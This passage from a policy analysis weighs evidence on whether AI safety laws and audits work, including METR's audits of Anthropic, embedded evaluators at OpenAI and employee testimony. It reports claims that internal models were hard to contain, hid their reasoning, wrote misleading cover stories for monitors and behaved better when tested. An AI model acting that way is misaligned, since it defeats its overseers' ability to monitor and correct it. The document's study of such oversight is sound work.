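| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without an incident. Ten such years don't rule out a risk of 25% a year.

A record without catastrophes also does little to show which of two countries is safer. If the yearly risk is 1% in one and 5% in the other, their chances of going a decade without a catastrophe are about 90% and 60%. Such a decade is therefore only 1.5 times as likely in the safer country, although the other country's yearly risk is five times as high.

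Combining the records of ten companies over 30 years gives 300 company-years of evidence only if the companies' risks are independent and stay the same. AI companies use similar training methods, so they may share the same flaw. Their models also change so fast that a safe year with an old model is weak evidence about the next one.

Near misses, such as the losses of control during testing that California alleges at OpenAI, are frequent enough to compare from year to year. If a company had 80 one year and 40 the next, with the same number of tests and equally good monitoring, chance alone would almost never produce so large a fall. The remaining assumption is that fewer near misses in testing mean a lower risk of catastrophe, which is plausible, but there have been too few catastrophes to check it.

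### Incident reports and enforcement records

Because outcomes are so hard to measure, it makes sense to look directly at the earlier steps between a law and its effects. Mandatory incident reports come closest to the last step, harm, but they cover only what companies notice and the law requires them to report. If California's first annual summary lists no critical incidents, this could mean that none happened, that companies failed to detect them, or that any incidents fell below the law's high threshold, as the July intrusion apparently did.

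The details in a report can be more useful than the number of reports. If each report gives the date a problem began and the date the company found it, a regulator can calculate how long detection takes. A drop from 60 days to 10 would be a real change in what developers do, even if the number of reports doubled. However, this measure also leaves out problems that nobody has found yet.

Enforcement records mainly show what regulators and prosecutors do and, when a case ends with findings, what a company did. A small number of cases may mean that companies obey the law or that nobody is checking, so a reader needs to know how many inspections took place and how the regulator chose them. Suppose one regulator finds ten violations in 20 inspections that followed complaints, and another finds ten in 200 inspections of randomly chosen systems. The second regulator can estimate that about 5% of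 systems break the rules, but the first can't conclude that half of them do, because people complain about the worst systems.

A count of cases under AI laws can also miss relevant records, such as California's suit against OpenAI, which rests on older law. Until a court rules, that suit is evidence that the state is active, but not that its allegations are true.

### Checking a company's claims against its records

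An auditor with access to internal records can check what a company says about itself, which the AI Safety Index's reviewers can't do with the mostly public documents they have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has checked Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models this way several times.

For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had a draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of a February 2026 report. They tried to mark where this non-public evidence shaped their conclusions, so that readers would know which conclusions they couldn't check for themselves.

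A public statement can be accurate and still leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, the company said AI was speeding up the work significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

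METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had trouble seeing how close the question was.

Audits like these show what developers do, which the country indices barely cover. They can also correct outsiders' impressions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had sped up just once, but that results from internal models make a general acceleration clear. METR's staff hadn't expected the acceleration to be so large.

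Readers, however, mostly have to trust the auditor's judgment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, although they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range that Mowshowitz gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Another evaluator could have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, and outsiders can't check it.

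A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing parts. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods that accelerate AI research could increase the risk that the audit was meant to assess. But even without full publication, a second evaluator could repeat the assessment under the same confidentiality rules, or a public body could read the full version in private. Either would provide some of the repeatability that Gisselquist asks of an index.

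### Evaluators inside the companies

Most audits begin after a company has written its report or finished its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, points out that the Hugging Face intrusion in July arose well before outsiders usually test a model. The risk also depends on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the intrusion supports its case.

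In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

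OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a narrower job. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this arrangement close to contract work.

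| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
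| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable.

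The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so Transluce could discover a similar weakness and be unable to tell the public. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the committee is part of the organisation it oversees.

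Some of the terms help readers judge the limits. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff said. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm an important point still won't know what it was, but they will know to be less confident in the conclusion.

Stronger rights for the evaluator don't guarantee that the public sees more evidence. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but the company removed nothing. In the assessment of research acceleration, METR had much deeper access, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The difference probably arose because the first team read little besides the company's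 internal report, while the second saw details that competitors would want. An index that rewarded companies for making few redactions would therefore favour those that show their evaluators the least.

Embedded evaluators can observe activities and what developers do, including whether staff follow the company's written procedures. They may also see failures that never become public. What they learn could still mislead them or their readers in several ways:

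- Evaluators may become more sympathetic to the people they work beside. OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends.
- Money can compromise them. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate it, and itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.
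- Two evaluators may not mean the same thing by a good result. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.
- A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

Companies also choose whether to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. These four companies score highest in the AI Safety Index. Such a pilot can help test whether the index ranks those four correctly, but not whether the companies with failing grades are more dangerous, because none of them took part.

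### What staff say

Employees can see problems before anyone evaluates or reports them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

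OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that employees have these doubts.

This testimony concerns what developers do and the dangers they see in their own tests, which no country index covers and company scorecards mostly can't capture. In November 2026 it was also more up to date than the AI Safety Index, whose evidence stopped in June. But it can't show how common the doubts are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. Some of the two dozen sources may also have heard the same account from the same colleague, which would make them weaker evidence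 than two dozen independent accounts.

The sources' interests can make their claims more or less credible, but considering those interests can't replace checking the facts. A company can sound impressive by saying that its model is too powerful to release. Employees who own shares could lose money by saying that the company's products may never be safe to sell, which makes that claim somewhat more credible.

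Some of the claims are specific enough to check. Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether it could detect reasoning relevant to subversion. If Apollo finds hidden reasoning in its own tests, that would be independent evidence for the sources' claim. If it finds none, the result will be harder to interpret, because a model that hides its reasoning well would produce the same result as one that doesn't hide it.

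Apollo's terms also let it publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo has its own evidence. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and keeps Apollo from giving readers weak evidence. Journalists don't have to meet either condition, so an employee with a warning but no documents may reach the public sooner through the press than through Apollo.
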